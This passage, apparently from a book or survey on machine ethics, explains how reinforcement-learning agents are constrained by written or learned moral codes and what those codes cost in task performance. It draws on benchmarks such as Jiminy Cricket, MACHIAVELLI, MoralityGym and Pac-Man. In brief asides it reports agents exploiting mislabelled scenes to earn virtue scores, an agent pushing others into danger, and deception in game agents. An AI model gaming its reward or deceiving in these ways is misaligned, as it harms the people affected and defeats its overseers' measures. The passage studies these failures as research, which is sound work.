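Researchers can test codes learned from objections, demonstrations and comparisons in the same way. They run the agent on its task under each code and measure how many immoral actions it takes per run and how much task return it loses compared with an agent without a code. People, not the code, have to judge which actions were immoral.

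### From a lax code to a strict one

Many learned codes rely on a classifier, a program that scores each action by how likely it is to be wrong. The designer picks a threshold, and the code forbids every action that scores above it. Suppose a classifier scores the garden at 0.80, the street at 0.25 and the bypass at 0.05.

| Threshold | The code forbids | Immoral actions per run | Task return | Return lost |
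| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Nothing | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Garden | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.2 | Garden and street | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Lowering the threshold makes the code stricter, and plotting the lost return against the number of immoral actions gives a trade-off curve. The first reduction in the threshold lowers the return by 6 points and prevents one crossing per run. The second lowers the return by another 6 points but prevents no more immoral actions, because nobody minded the robot being on the street. A budget that allows some crossings gives results between the first two rows. For example, a robot that crosses in a quarter of its runs loses 4.5 points.

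A perfect code would forbid only the garden. It would still lower the score by 6 points, the difference between the forbidden short cut and the best acceptable route. If the street were as short as the garden route, the same code would not lower the score at all. A large loss therefore doesn't prove that a code is bad, and a small loss may only mean that the task offered few tempting short cuts.

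Errors in a learned code can also reduce task performance, as in the last row of the table. The false positive on the street would have no effect in a code that allowed the garden, since the robot would not use the street anyway. It would matter only if someone also banned the garden, and that ban would then seem to lower performance by 12 points instead of 6. Researchers who test norms one at a time can miss such combinations.

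### When a doubtful ban is worth its cost

A designer who isn't sure that crossing the garden is wrong can compare the expected harm of allowing it with the return lost by banning it. Suppose a crossing does 20 points of harm if it is wrong and none if it is not, and p is the probability that it is wrong. Allowing the crossing has an expected harm of 20p, while banning it always lowers the return by 6 points. The ban is better if 20p is greater than 6, so p must exceed 0.3. In general, p must exceed the return lost divided by the harm a wrong crossing does.

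The robot that learned from objections started with a probability of 0.2, which is too low to justify a ban by this calculation. A single complaint raised it to 0.80, well above the threshold. But if the code already forbids the street by mistake, the robot's next best route is the bypass, so the ban loses it 12 points and the threshold rises to 0.6. One false positive can therefore make a justified ban seem not worth the lost points.

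The weak point of this calculation is the figure of 20, because someone has to express the harm in the same units as parcel deliveries, just as a penalty does. People who think trespass is wrong whatever the benefit would reject that conversion. Making the harm infinite would not help them, because the threshold would fall to zero and the code would forbid even the bypass, which scores 0.05. They would still have to decide how sure to be that an action is wrong before banning it absolutely.

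### Three written codes in a driving simulation

It is easiest to see what a code costs when it contains no learning errors. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, compared three codes that they had written themselves. They keep the task and the code apart and look for the policy π that solves

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

V^π is the task value of policy π. The "moral principle" ρ is a test that a whole policy either passes or fails. If no policy passes, the method returns nothing, which is a sign that the designer should reconsider the system.

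The optimization variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later times weighted less. The task value and all three codes are linear in these numbers, so standard linear programming can find the best policy that satisfies a given code.

Each code's structure comes from an ethical theory. In divine command theory, acts are wrong if a god forbids them. Its code lists forbidden states, and the agent may not take any action that has a chance of reaching one. In the theory of prima facie duties, people have several duties that can conflict. Its code adds a penalty whenever the agent neglects a duty and requires the expected total penalty to stay within a tolerance. In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. Its code allows only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state of a recorded run.

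The test used a simulated car that made three journeys through a city. Speed limits were 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour, and the car could drive at the limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. Each road had heavy pedestrian traffic with a probability of 0.2. Without a code, the car took the shortest route and always drove above the limit. Svegliato and colleagues call driving above the limit "hazardous" and driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic "inconsiderate".

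The "price of morality" measures how much a code reduces task performance. It is the largest gap in value, across all states, between the best policy without the code and the best policy with it. The table gives this gap as a percentage of the unrestricted policy's value.

| Code | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden states: hazardous | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
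| Forbidden states: hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars: cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars: cautious, avoiding highways and campuses | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The second and sixth rows are identical, although one code comes from divine command theory and the other from virtue ethics. Both codes led the car to drive at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. The loss in task performance depended on what each code allowed the car to do, regardless of the ethical theory behind it.

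The increase in travel time also depended on the journey. Avoiding highways and the areas around the school and college added little further time on the third journey, but on the second it brought the total increase to 94%, roughly doubling the travel time. Even the effect of a simple ban on speeding varies with the driver's speed. Slowing from 35 to 25 miles per hour on a city street adds 40% to the driving time, while slowing from 85 to 75 on a highway adds only 13%.

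The last row does not quite fit the paper's definition of the virtue code. The code permits an action if any exemplar took it, so adding exemplars should only permit more actions, and the loss in task performance could not increase. The figures make sense only if every exemplar in that setting avoided the highways and campuses.

The three duty rows show part of a trade-off curve. On the first journey, each cut of 3 in the tolerance lowered task performance by about 4 percentage points. At a tolerance of 9, the car used its allowance on the first road, sometimes speeding in light traffic but driving at the limit in heavy traffic.

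Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car. It was never allowed to exceed the speed limit in heavy traffic. At most once per journey on average, it could drive above the limit in light traffic or at the limit in heavy traffic. Each expert programmed the car twice, once by changing the rewards and once by setting the duties, penalties and tolerance of the duty code. With the duty code, every expert produced the best permitted policy, which had exactly one violation. Most of the policies based on changed rewards were either too aggressive or slower than necessary. The experts took an average of 24 minutes with the duty code and 45 with rewards.

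The result agrees with the earlier argument about fixed penalties. But seven people is a small sample, and the task suited the duty code. "At most once on average" is a budget, so experts using the duty code could enter it directly as a tolerance, while those who changed the rewards had to find numbers that produced it.

### Codes that count other people's welfare

The car's codes concerned its own speed and route. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) extended the method to codes based on the welfare of others. A moral community is the set of beings whose welfare counts. In the paper's test, it consisted of the other cars where two lanes merge into one. A car with the right of way can let another in or keep going, and every car loses 1 point for each time step it waits.

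Nashed and colleagues wrote three codes, each with a tolerance:

- Act utilitarianism permits an action if the expected total for the other cars is within the tolerance of the highest total any action would give.
- The Golden Rule permits an action if it does not reduce any single car's expected value by more than the tolerance.
- The veil of ignorance, from the philosopher John Rawls, hides certain facts, such as which lane a car is in. The car's own prospects must then be within the tolerance of those of any other car in the same position.

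Without a code, the car never gives way. The next table shows the tolerances at which each code led to each kind of behaviour.

| Code | No policy passes | Always gives way | Sometimes gives way | Never gives way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism | – | Below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | From 3.8 |
| Golden Rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | From 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with a higher accident risk | Below 0.5 | – | – | From 0.5 |
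| Veil of ignorance, lane hidden | Below 1.69 | – | – | From 1.69 |

At a tolerance of 1, the utilitarian car always gives way, the Golden Rule car never does, and no deterministic policy meets the tolerance under the veil of ignorance. A tolerance therefore has meaning only within its code, so it is hard to define "equally strict" versions of two codes. The trade-off curve avoids this problem by comparing codes by their results.

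The price of morality is an imperfect measure of those results because it records only the largest loss in any state. Raising the tolerance sometimes let the utilitarian car find a policy that was better for its task, but the improvement was in other states, so the price did not change.

Codes that judge actions by their effects also depend on a correct model of those effects. Nashed and colleagues replaced the model of how the car's moves affect others with one that treated every outcome as equally likely. The same codes then imposed no useful restrictions, and the utilitarian and Golden Rule cars never gave way at any tolerance.

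### A learned conscience in text adventures

The driving codes were exact because their designers wrote them. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested a learned code in 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open the door", and earns points for solving puzzles.

A group of computer science students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally significant action a player could take. They graded each bad action from 1 to 3, with murder graded 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. They marked an action as immoral if it was bad in some respect according to at least one of several ethical traditions, even if something else could justify it. The immorality of a run is the sum of the grades for harm to others, so it reflects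 both the number of harmful actions and their severity.

These games often reward bad behaviour. On the routes human experts wrote to finish them quickly, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent following even a perfect moral code would therefore have to give up some points or earn them another way.

The agent without a code was CALM, which uses one language model to suggest plausible commands and a learned action value Q to choose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues added an "artificial conscience", a second language model that had trained on short everyday scenarios with moral labels. It gives a command a a score f(a) for how immoral it seems, and the agent changes the command's value in context c to

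Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if f(a) is above the threshold, and Q(c, a) otherwise

A deduction of 10 is so large in these games that it works almost like a ban. Unlike a shield, the deduction always leaves the agent a command to choose. If every suggested command scores above the threshold, all of them lose 10 and the agent picks the one it would have picked anyway.

In another version, the conscience used the students' own labels. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perfectly informed conscience an oracle. The agents started from five different points in each game.

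| Agent | Immorality per run | Percentage of available points earned | Relative immorality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| No code | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Learned conscience | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

Relative immorality is the immorality per run divided by the percentage of points earned. The division adjusts for progress, since an agent that gets further may have to do more wrong on the way. Judged by immorality per run alone, the human experts would look worse than an agent that typed commands at random.

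The paper's text reports that the learned conscience reduced immorality by 64% and lowered it in 23 of the 25 games. Its per-game results show a 39% reduction, from 3.13 to 1.90, with immorality falling in 22 games. The 64% figure probably comes from dividing the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction. In the other 23, immorality fell by about a quarter.

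The learned conscience lowered scores very little on average, but all the agents earned less than 4% of the available points. An agent skilled enough to finish a game would encounter many more puzzles that reward theft or violence, and a code might reduce its score much more. The conscience reduced immoral actions throughout training, so it helped even before the agent had learned from its mistakes.

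### Separating the code from the classifier

An agent can misbehave because its code is too weak or because its classifier misses bad actions. Hendrycks and colleagues varied both. They tested the near-ban and a milder reward penalty of 0.5, each with the learned classifier and with the oracle's labels. The figures below show immorality per run, with the percentage of points earned in brackets.

| | Learned classifier | Oracle |
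| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty of 0.5 on the reward | 2.15 (3.68%) | 1.26 (3.64%) |
| Deduction of 10 from the action's value | 1.90 (3.64%) | 0.13 (3.52%) |

The bottom row uses the same rule and changes only the source of the labels for immoral actions. Better labels removed 1.77 of the remaining 1.90, so nearly all the immorality left under the learned conscience came from its false negatives. These errors are unsurprising, because the classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard test of everyday moral questions. It also received only the command, in the form "I take the lamp", without the surrounding scene, so it had no information about whose lamp it was.

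The columns show that the near-ban improved on the penalty by only 0.25 with the learned classifier, but by 1.13 with the oracle. A strict rule seems to help most when the labels are good. The comparison is not entirely fair to penalties, since a larger penalty might have deterred more immoral actions. A penalty can also take into account what happened after an action, which can't be judged from the command alone.

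The effect of false positives is harder to see in these figures. If they had substantially reduced task performance, the agent with the learned classifier should have earned fewer points than the one with the oracle, but it earned slightly more. With scores this low, the difference may be due to chance.

Two other variations kept the size of the deduction the same. In one, the agent subtracted 10 times the classifier's score from every command, with no threshold, so even mildly suspicious commands lost some value. Immorality rose to 2.42 and the points earned fell to 3.08%. In the other, Hendrycks and colleagues used a classifier trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. Its agent earned more points (3.96%) and had a higher immorality of 2.44, but caused less of the most serious harm, averaging 0.040 for grade 3 actions compared with 0.054. Which classifier is better depends on how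 much more weight is given to serious harms, such as murder, than to lesser ones, such as theft.

### Later methods on the same games

A fixed deduction for each action does not solve the locking-gate problem. In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) therefore added a moral constraint to the training objective and enforced it with a Lagrangian method. They argue that earlier methods ignored the moral value of future states, which limited their ability to find good trade-offs.

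In *Stay Moral and Explore*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) combined a policy for the task with one for moral behaviour. They reported better task performance and less immoral behaviour than competing methods in various Jiminy Cricket games. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced Human-guided Morality Awareness Learning (HuMAL), designed to learn a particular person's values from a small amount of feedback. They tested it with real people's feedback as well as simulated feedback, which few studies in this field have done. HuMAL improved task performance and reduced immoral behaviour in a variety of games, and adapted to different personal values.

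A moral code can improve an agent's task performance if it happens to steer the agent away from useless commands. In the game *Enchanter*, the original conscience doubled the points earned, from 1.79% to 3.57%, but in *Ballyhoo* they fell from 2.47% to 1.01%. Such gains are possible because the agents in these games are far from perfect, and they might disappear in an agent that learns better. Removing actions can never raise the highest return that a task allows, so a perfectly trained agent could only lose points.

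### Several moral codes on five games

Most studies compare a single code with none. Sagar, in *Patronus*, compared several on five of the Jiminy Cricket games. The codes use moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with a matching vice such as harm or cheating. A language model labelled the scenes that the students had marked. The agent then changed its action values to

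Q′ = Q − 10 × Σ wᵢ(viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

where vice and virtue are 0 or 1 for each foundation and wᵢ is the weight on it. With equal weights of 0.2, a single vice costs 2 points. An action that is both kind and dishonest costs nothing, because the two cancel out.

The weights for three other codes came from a survey in which Americans who described themselves as liberal, moderate or conservative rated the importance of each foundation. Liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the foundations nearly equally.

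| Code | Percentage of available points earned | Vices per 1% of points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.55 | 0.09 |
| Learned conscience from 2021 | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | 6.29 | 0.03 |
| Liberal weights | 6.43 | 0.03 |
| Moderate weights | 6.35 | 0.03 |
| Conservative weights | 5.82 | 0.04 |

The four new codes used labels of the game scenes, as an oracle does, and Sagar scored the agents with the same labels. The 2021 conscience made its predictions from the command alone, so the large gap between it and the new codes is mostly not evidence for using five foundations. A fairer comparison would give the original single-score code labels of the same quality.

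The four new codes use the same labels and rule, so the differences in their results come from their weights or from chance. These differences are small, with the liberal agent accumulating the least harm (0.79) and the conservative agent the most (0.88), as expected from their weights. However, harm made up 63.5% of all labels and betrayal only 1.7%, so the games offered few situations in which the weight on loyalty could affect an agent's behavior.

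It is also surprising that the 2021 conscience performed worse than no code on both measures. Part of the explanation is that these five games are not its best, since it reduced immorality by only about 16% on them in the original per-game results. The ratio in the last column also depends on how many points the agent earned. Its virtues minus its vices came to −2.3, compared with −2.7 without a code, which suggests that it did slightly less wrong in total but had a worse ratio because it earned fewer points.

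Label errors let the agents score for virtue without acting virtuously. In *Enchanter*, the game warns players who try to walk into danger, and the language model labelled these warnings as acts of care by the player. The moderate agent exploited this more than the others, which explains much of its high virtue score. Sagar checked 150 of the labels by hand, fully agreeing with 71% and entirely rejecting 19%. With *Enchanter* excluded, vices were still lower for equal weights (0.02) than for no code (0.06).

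### Points and violations in MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions, and labels record whether each one involves wrongs such as deception, theft or killing, whether it harms others' well-being and whether it increases the player's power.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the games to compare two ways of applying a learned code. Pan and colleagues' artificial conscience makes deductions from action values during training, like the one in Jiminy Cricket. The new method leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its policy with a classifier's preferences when it acts:

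π(a) = (1 − α) × P_task(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

At α = 0 only the game's points matter, and at α = 1 only the classifier does. Mixing the two lets a designer change the code without retraining the agent, but it is weaker than a ban. If the agent is certain to choose the garden and the classifier gives that choice a probability of zero, the robot still crosses the garden in half its runs at α = 0.5.

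Violations in the table are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Game points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |
| Mixed policy, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Mixed policy, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
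| Language model (Llama 2) | 12.8 | 104 | 107 | 81 |
| Llama 2 with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 | 108 | 77 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 34 | 30 |

For total violations, the conscience seems to offer a much better trade-off than the method of Mujtaba and colleagues. It removed 35% of violations and lost 7% of the points, while their mixed policy at α = 0.5 removed 38% and lost 47%. Mujtaba and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method aligns agents better than the conscience does.

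This comparison is slightly unfair to the mixed policy because the conscience penalised all kinds of harm at once, while each mixed agent, and each oracle, targeted only one. The column for all violations averages over these agents, and an agent told only to avoid killing may go on lying and stealing. The mixed policy often did better than the conscience on the kind of harm it targeted. Deception fell to 79 at α = 0.5, compared with 98 for the conscience, although the agent again gave up far more points.

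The classifiers averaged about 89% accuracy and recognised about 90% of violations, but they could still produce many false positives where violations are rare. If 5% of the available actions were violations and the classifier wrongly flagged 11% of the others, about seven in ten flagged actions would be acceptable. An agent that avoided every flagged action would therefore give up points unnecessarily.

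The table cannot show how much of the loss came from such errors. In Jiminy Cricket, the oracle's labels restricted an agent that was still trying to score points. In MACHIAVELLI, the oracle only minimises violations and scores barely higher than random play. The MACHIAVELLI comparison has no agent trained for points with perfect labels, which would be needed to separate the points lost by avoiding forbidden short cuts from those lost to the classifier's mistakes.

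The language-model rows are of limited use for judging current systems because the model tested was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023. It earned about as many points as random play, so its violations do not show how a capable language model behaves when wrongdoing would help it. The ethical instruction reduced total violations from 104 to 97 but did not reduce deception.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes MAC-Bench, a newer benchmark that puts language-model agents in settings closer to office work. It measures the trade-off between completing a task and obeying rules when the agent is under pressure to succeed. Its 847 rules come from sources such as European and Chinese data protection law, the EU AI Act and common security standards. A program turns them into 4,128 scenarios with their own databases and file systems, and varies the details so that a model cannot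 rely on memorised answers. Written rules make violations easier to identify than in a text adventure, but they set a different standard from people's moral judgements, because an agent could obey every rule and still do something that the people affected would object to.

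## When norms conflict or need exceptions

Norms can also leave an agent with no way to comply. Suppose people have taught the delivery robot to stay off private lawns and never to hold up an ambulance. An ambulance comes up behind the robot on a narrow street, and the robot can only make room by pulling onto a lawn. Any action that keeps it off the lawn, including stopping, holds up the ambulance. F(s) then contains every action the robot could take.

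A flat list of bans does not help here. A shield would find no permitted action and switch to a default policy, which might stop the robot in front of the ambulance. The conscience from the Jiminy Cricket games would not change the robot's choice.

A designer could rank the norms in advance, so that the robot pulls over if making way for ambulances ranks above staying off lawns. The robot could instead choose the action that breaks the fewest norms, but here the options tie. It could also reason about which norm applies, since the people who objected to robots on lawns may not have meant to include emergencies.

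### Ranking the norms

*MoralityGym* tests the first approach with 98 problems based on trolley dilemmas. Each takes place on a grid with tracks, trolleys, levers and characters, who may be humans, animals or robots. The agent can move in four directions, stay still, or interact, which flips a lever or pushes an adjacent character. It earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 100 if a trolley hits it, and loses a small amount for each step. Harm to others does not affect the task reward.

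A norm in this benchmark has four parts: a description of a pattern, such as pushing someone to their death; a measure from 0 to 1 of how far a policy shows that pattern; a force, which sets the norm's priority; and a statement of whether the norm requires or prohibits the pattern. No two norms in a ranking may have the same force. A policy's score on a prohibition is 1 minus the measure, so a policy that never pushes anyone scores 1.

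The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on the individual norms. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight is

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers significant. With β = 0.01 and two norms, the higher weight is (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200. A third norm would have a weight of 20,200 and a fourth 2,040,200.

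In one problem, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch that sends the trolley towards three people instead, or push one bystander in front of it. One norm prohibits personal harm, which here means pushing someone, and the other prohibits deaths, measured as the number of deaths divided by five. The weights produce the following scores.

| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
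| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The ranking resolves the conflict in opposite ways in the two columns. In the first column, the lower-ranked norm only breaks the tie between the two choices that involve no pushing, and saving two more people adds just 0.002 to the score.

The weights only approximate a strict ranking. The norms behave like very large penalties, so a small enough risk of breaking one can always be outweighed. Raising the probability of a push by 0.001 lowers the weighted sum by 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, exactly as much as saving one more of the five people raises it. Under the first ranking, the agent would therefore accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of pushing someone if doing so saved two lives. A smaller β lowers the risk that the agent will accept, but not to zero.

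A designer may also be unsure which ranking is right. They could weight each column by the probability that its ranking is correct. Flipping the switch then beats pushing the bystander if there is more than about a 28% chance that avoiding personal harm should come first. But this assumes that a point in one column matters as much as a point in the other, and nothing in how the scores are constructed supports that. A simpler argument for the switch is that each action is the best choice under one ranking, but under the other ranking the switch is second best and pushing is the worst.

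The experiments used four rankings.

| Ranking | Norms, from strongest to weakest |
| --- | --- |
| Utility | Minimise harm to humans, then animals, then robots |
| Utility with agent harm | The same, with the agent's own safety between animals and robots |
| Dual process | Avoid personal harm to humans, minimise humans harmed, then the same pair for animals and for robots |
| Dual process with agent harm | The same, with the agent's own safety just above minimising robots harmed |

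The name "dual process" comes from a theory in psychology that people react to direct, personal harm with fast emotional aversion, but weigh numbers more deliberately when harm is indirect. The designers used research in psychology and philosophy to justify all four rankings. The scores measure agreement with the designers' rankings, because the designers did not ask people to rank the norms or judge what the agents did.

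### Why random agents scored so well

*MoralityGym* compared four trained agents with one that chose its actions at random. The plain agent learned only from the task reward. The reward-shaping agent learned from the same reward minus 50 times the moral cost of each step, which depends on the norms it has broken and their weights. The other two had a moral cost limit of zero, as in a constrained MDP. One enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, and the other used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update so that the policy's estimated cost stays within the limit. The table shows five of the 14 combinations of task and ranking.

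| Task and ranking | Reward shaping | CPO | Plain | Lagrangian | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push, switch or sacrifice itself (dual process with agent harm) | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.955 |
| Push (dual process) | 0.889 | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| One switch (utility) | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.297 |
| Seventh switch layout (utility) | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
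| Switch or sacrifice itself (utility with agent harm) | 0.818 | 0.667 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.278 |

The random agent scored 0.955 in the first row because of how the norms are weighted. With several norms and β = 0.01, the top norm accounts for about 99% of the score, and in this task the top norm prohibits pushing. An agent moving at random rarely stands beside a character and pushes at the wrong moment, so it gets nearly the maximum score. The plain agent scored only 0.192, probably because it had learned to push others into danger to avoid losing 100 points itself. The random agent also did badly where preventing harm takes a deliberate act, such as flipping the right switch.

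The same weights can also make failures on lower-ranked norms barely visible in the overall score. In the version of the first task with human characters, the agent's own safety ranks third of four norms, and an agent that always sacrificed itself would lose only 0.0001 of its score. The benchmark's separate results for each norm show that agents trained with CPO and with reward shaping both neglected their own safety in this way. The ranking requires this if the agent can only protect people by sacrificing itself, but even a pointless sacrifice would hardly change the overall score.

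Reward shaping had the best score in all 14 combinations. The Lagrangian agent scored below random in 13 of them, and in six it did worse than the plain agent, which had no moral training. This is surprising, since with a limit of zero every violation should increase the penalty for the next one.

The multiplier started at 0.001, which gave the Lagrangian agent almost no reason to avoid harm at first, while the reward-shaping agent faced the full penalty from the beginning. An agent that settles early on walking straight to its goal may stop trying the lever, and then it cannot learn, even under a high penalty, that the lever would have reduced the harm. This explanation would fit the four combinations in which the Lagrangian and plain agents have identical scores to three decimal places. But the appendix lists a step size of 15 for the multiplier, which would have taken it past 50 after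 about four of the 61 or so updates in most runs, so a slow start cannot be the whole explanation. Such a rapid rise might itself have disrupted learning.

The paper does not settle the question, and its comparison also mixes two software libraries, one for the plain and reward-shaping agents and another for CPO and the Lagrangian agent. CPO had the same library and limit of zero as the Lagrangian agent, yet it beat the random agent in 12 of the 14 combinations. The Lagrangian results are therefore weak evidence against budgets in general, but better evidence that adding a standard safety algorithm does not guarantee that an agent will respect a ranking.

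Each agent had only three training runs per problem. The paper also reports no task returns, although the benchmark's software can calculate them, so readers cannot tell how much task performance the reward-shaping agent sacrificed for its high scores.

The cost also handles repeated violations poorly. Pushing someone is an event, and the agent incurs a penalty only for the first push in each episode. After that, the norm against pushing gives it no reason to avoid a second push, although a separate norm about the number harmed still does. Because every norm needs a different force, the rankings also cannot represent two duties of equal weight. The paper acknowledges that this excludes tragic dilemmas, in which neither duty takes priority.

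### Choosing the least violation

Counting violations avoids the need for a complete ranking. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) develops a "normative supervisor" that checks every move of an agent that has already learned its task. At each step, the supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into a defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it. A theorem prover then identifies the actions that break a norm, and the supervisor removes them.

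If no action is left, the supervisor looks for a "lesser evil". One version counts the obligations that would go unmet if the agent took each action. The agent may then choose any action with the lowest count. Neufeld proves that this version always finds the actions with the fewest violations. The Pac-Man tests used a faster version that compares how many rules each action would respect with how many it would break, but this version lacks that guarantee.

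In these tests Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, which become edible for a while after it eats a power pellet. The agent had learned to hunt ghosts for points before the supervisor took over. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
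| Eat no ghosts, with a second norm against eating blue ones | 90.6% | 1,208 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the first set of norms, Pac-Man ate a ghost about once every 23 games. Neufeld traced all these violations to positions where every move was forbidden. Most often, Pac-Man was in a corridor with an edible ghost on either side. The only other possibility was a dead end with a ghost right beside it.

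The second row shows how to express a preference between violations. With two norms protecting the blue ghost, eating it counts as two violations and eating the orange one counts as one, so a trapped Pac-Man nearly always ate the orange ghost. This is a neat solution, but if a designer wrote the same norm twice in different words, its weight would double by accident. With a single norm for each, running over a person would count the same as running over a flower bed. Someone has to decide how serious each violation is, and this system expresses that decision through the number of norms.

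Another approach is to keep the agent out of dilemmas. If Pac-Man never eats a power pellet, the ghosts never become edible, so it cannot break the norm against eating them. Under this rule, the agent ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, even though winning does not require power pellets. This was partly because the pellets blocked its path and gave the ghosts more places to trap it. The agent had also learned its policy without the supervisor, so it kept trying forbidden moves, and its second choice was sometimes to stand still.

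Dargasz found the same problem on a map with two bridges, one blocked by a person who never moved. The agent had learned to take the blocked bridge because it was shorter. When a shield then stopped it from pushing the person off, the agent kept trying to cross there and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When it was trained with the shield in place, it used the other bridge, made all 1,000 deliveries and pushed nobody. A ban added after training can therefore seem to reduce task performance far more than it has to.

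The size of the environment also matters. In a miniature maze with one ghost, the supervisor stopped Pac-Man from eating the ghost in all 1,000 games, but the share of games won fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and the average score from 442 to 25. Neufeld suggests that the small maze had few safe places, so blocking a good move was more often fatal. Neufeld supplied all the norms in these tests, and no one else judged whether the agent had chosen the lesser evil.

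### Learning priorities from reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent should learn its priorities from people's corrections. An ordinary objection indicates only that an action was wrong, but here the person who objects, called the moral judge, also names the duty that the agent neglected and the fact that gave rise to that duty.

The agent stores what it has learned as rules of the form "if X, then do Y", along with a partial ranking of those rules. It then repeats the following steps.

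1. Observe the morally relevant facts and find the rules they trigger.
2. Check whether any single action would begin to fulfil all the triggered duties. If not, the rules conflict.
3. Drop any rule that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If the ranking does not settle the conflict, pick one consistent set of duties at random.
4. Remove every action that does not fit the remaining duties, and let the ordinary policy choose among the rest.
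5. If the judge objects, add the rule that the judge named, unless it is already there, and rank it above the rules the agent had acted on.

In the bridge example, the agent stands on the northern shore, someone is on the narrow bridge in front of it, and someone else is drowning on the far side. The agent has learned to wait if a person is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but it has not ranked these duties. They conflict here because a rescue has to begin with a step south, which waiting rules out. If the agent picks waiting at random, the shield removes the step south and leaves the other five actions. The judge then objects that the agent should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent ranks rescuing above waiting and will step onto the bridge the next time the two duties conflict.

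This one correction settles every later conflict between the two rules, wherever the people are. An agent that learned only that it was wrong to stand still in this position might not apply the lesson elsewhere.

The update may generalise too far, though. It ranks the new rule above every rule the agent had acted on, including any that did not cause the conflict. If the agent had been waiting for the pedestrian and also keeping off a flower bed, the correction would place rescue above both, even though the judge had said nothing about the flower bed. That result seems harmless, but others might not be. Two judges who disagree could also teach the agent to rank each rule above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to later work, and they assume that the designer has already specified which actions count as starting a rescue in every state.

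### Rescues and pushes on the bridge

The 2024 paper contains no experiments, but Dargasz built and tested such an agent. It used one neural network to deliver packages, another to rescue people, and a third to predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. A programmed judge put rescues first and corrected the agent for 100 episodes.

Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by Rodríguez Soto's method, which calculates how much weight the moral rewards need. Dargasz tested each agent over 1,000 episodes in which people moved predictably.

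| | Reason-based agent | Agent with weighted rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

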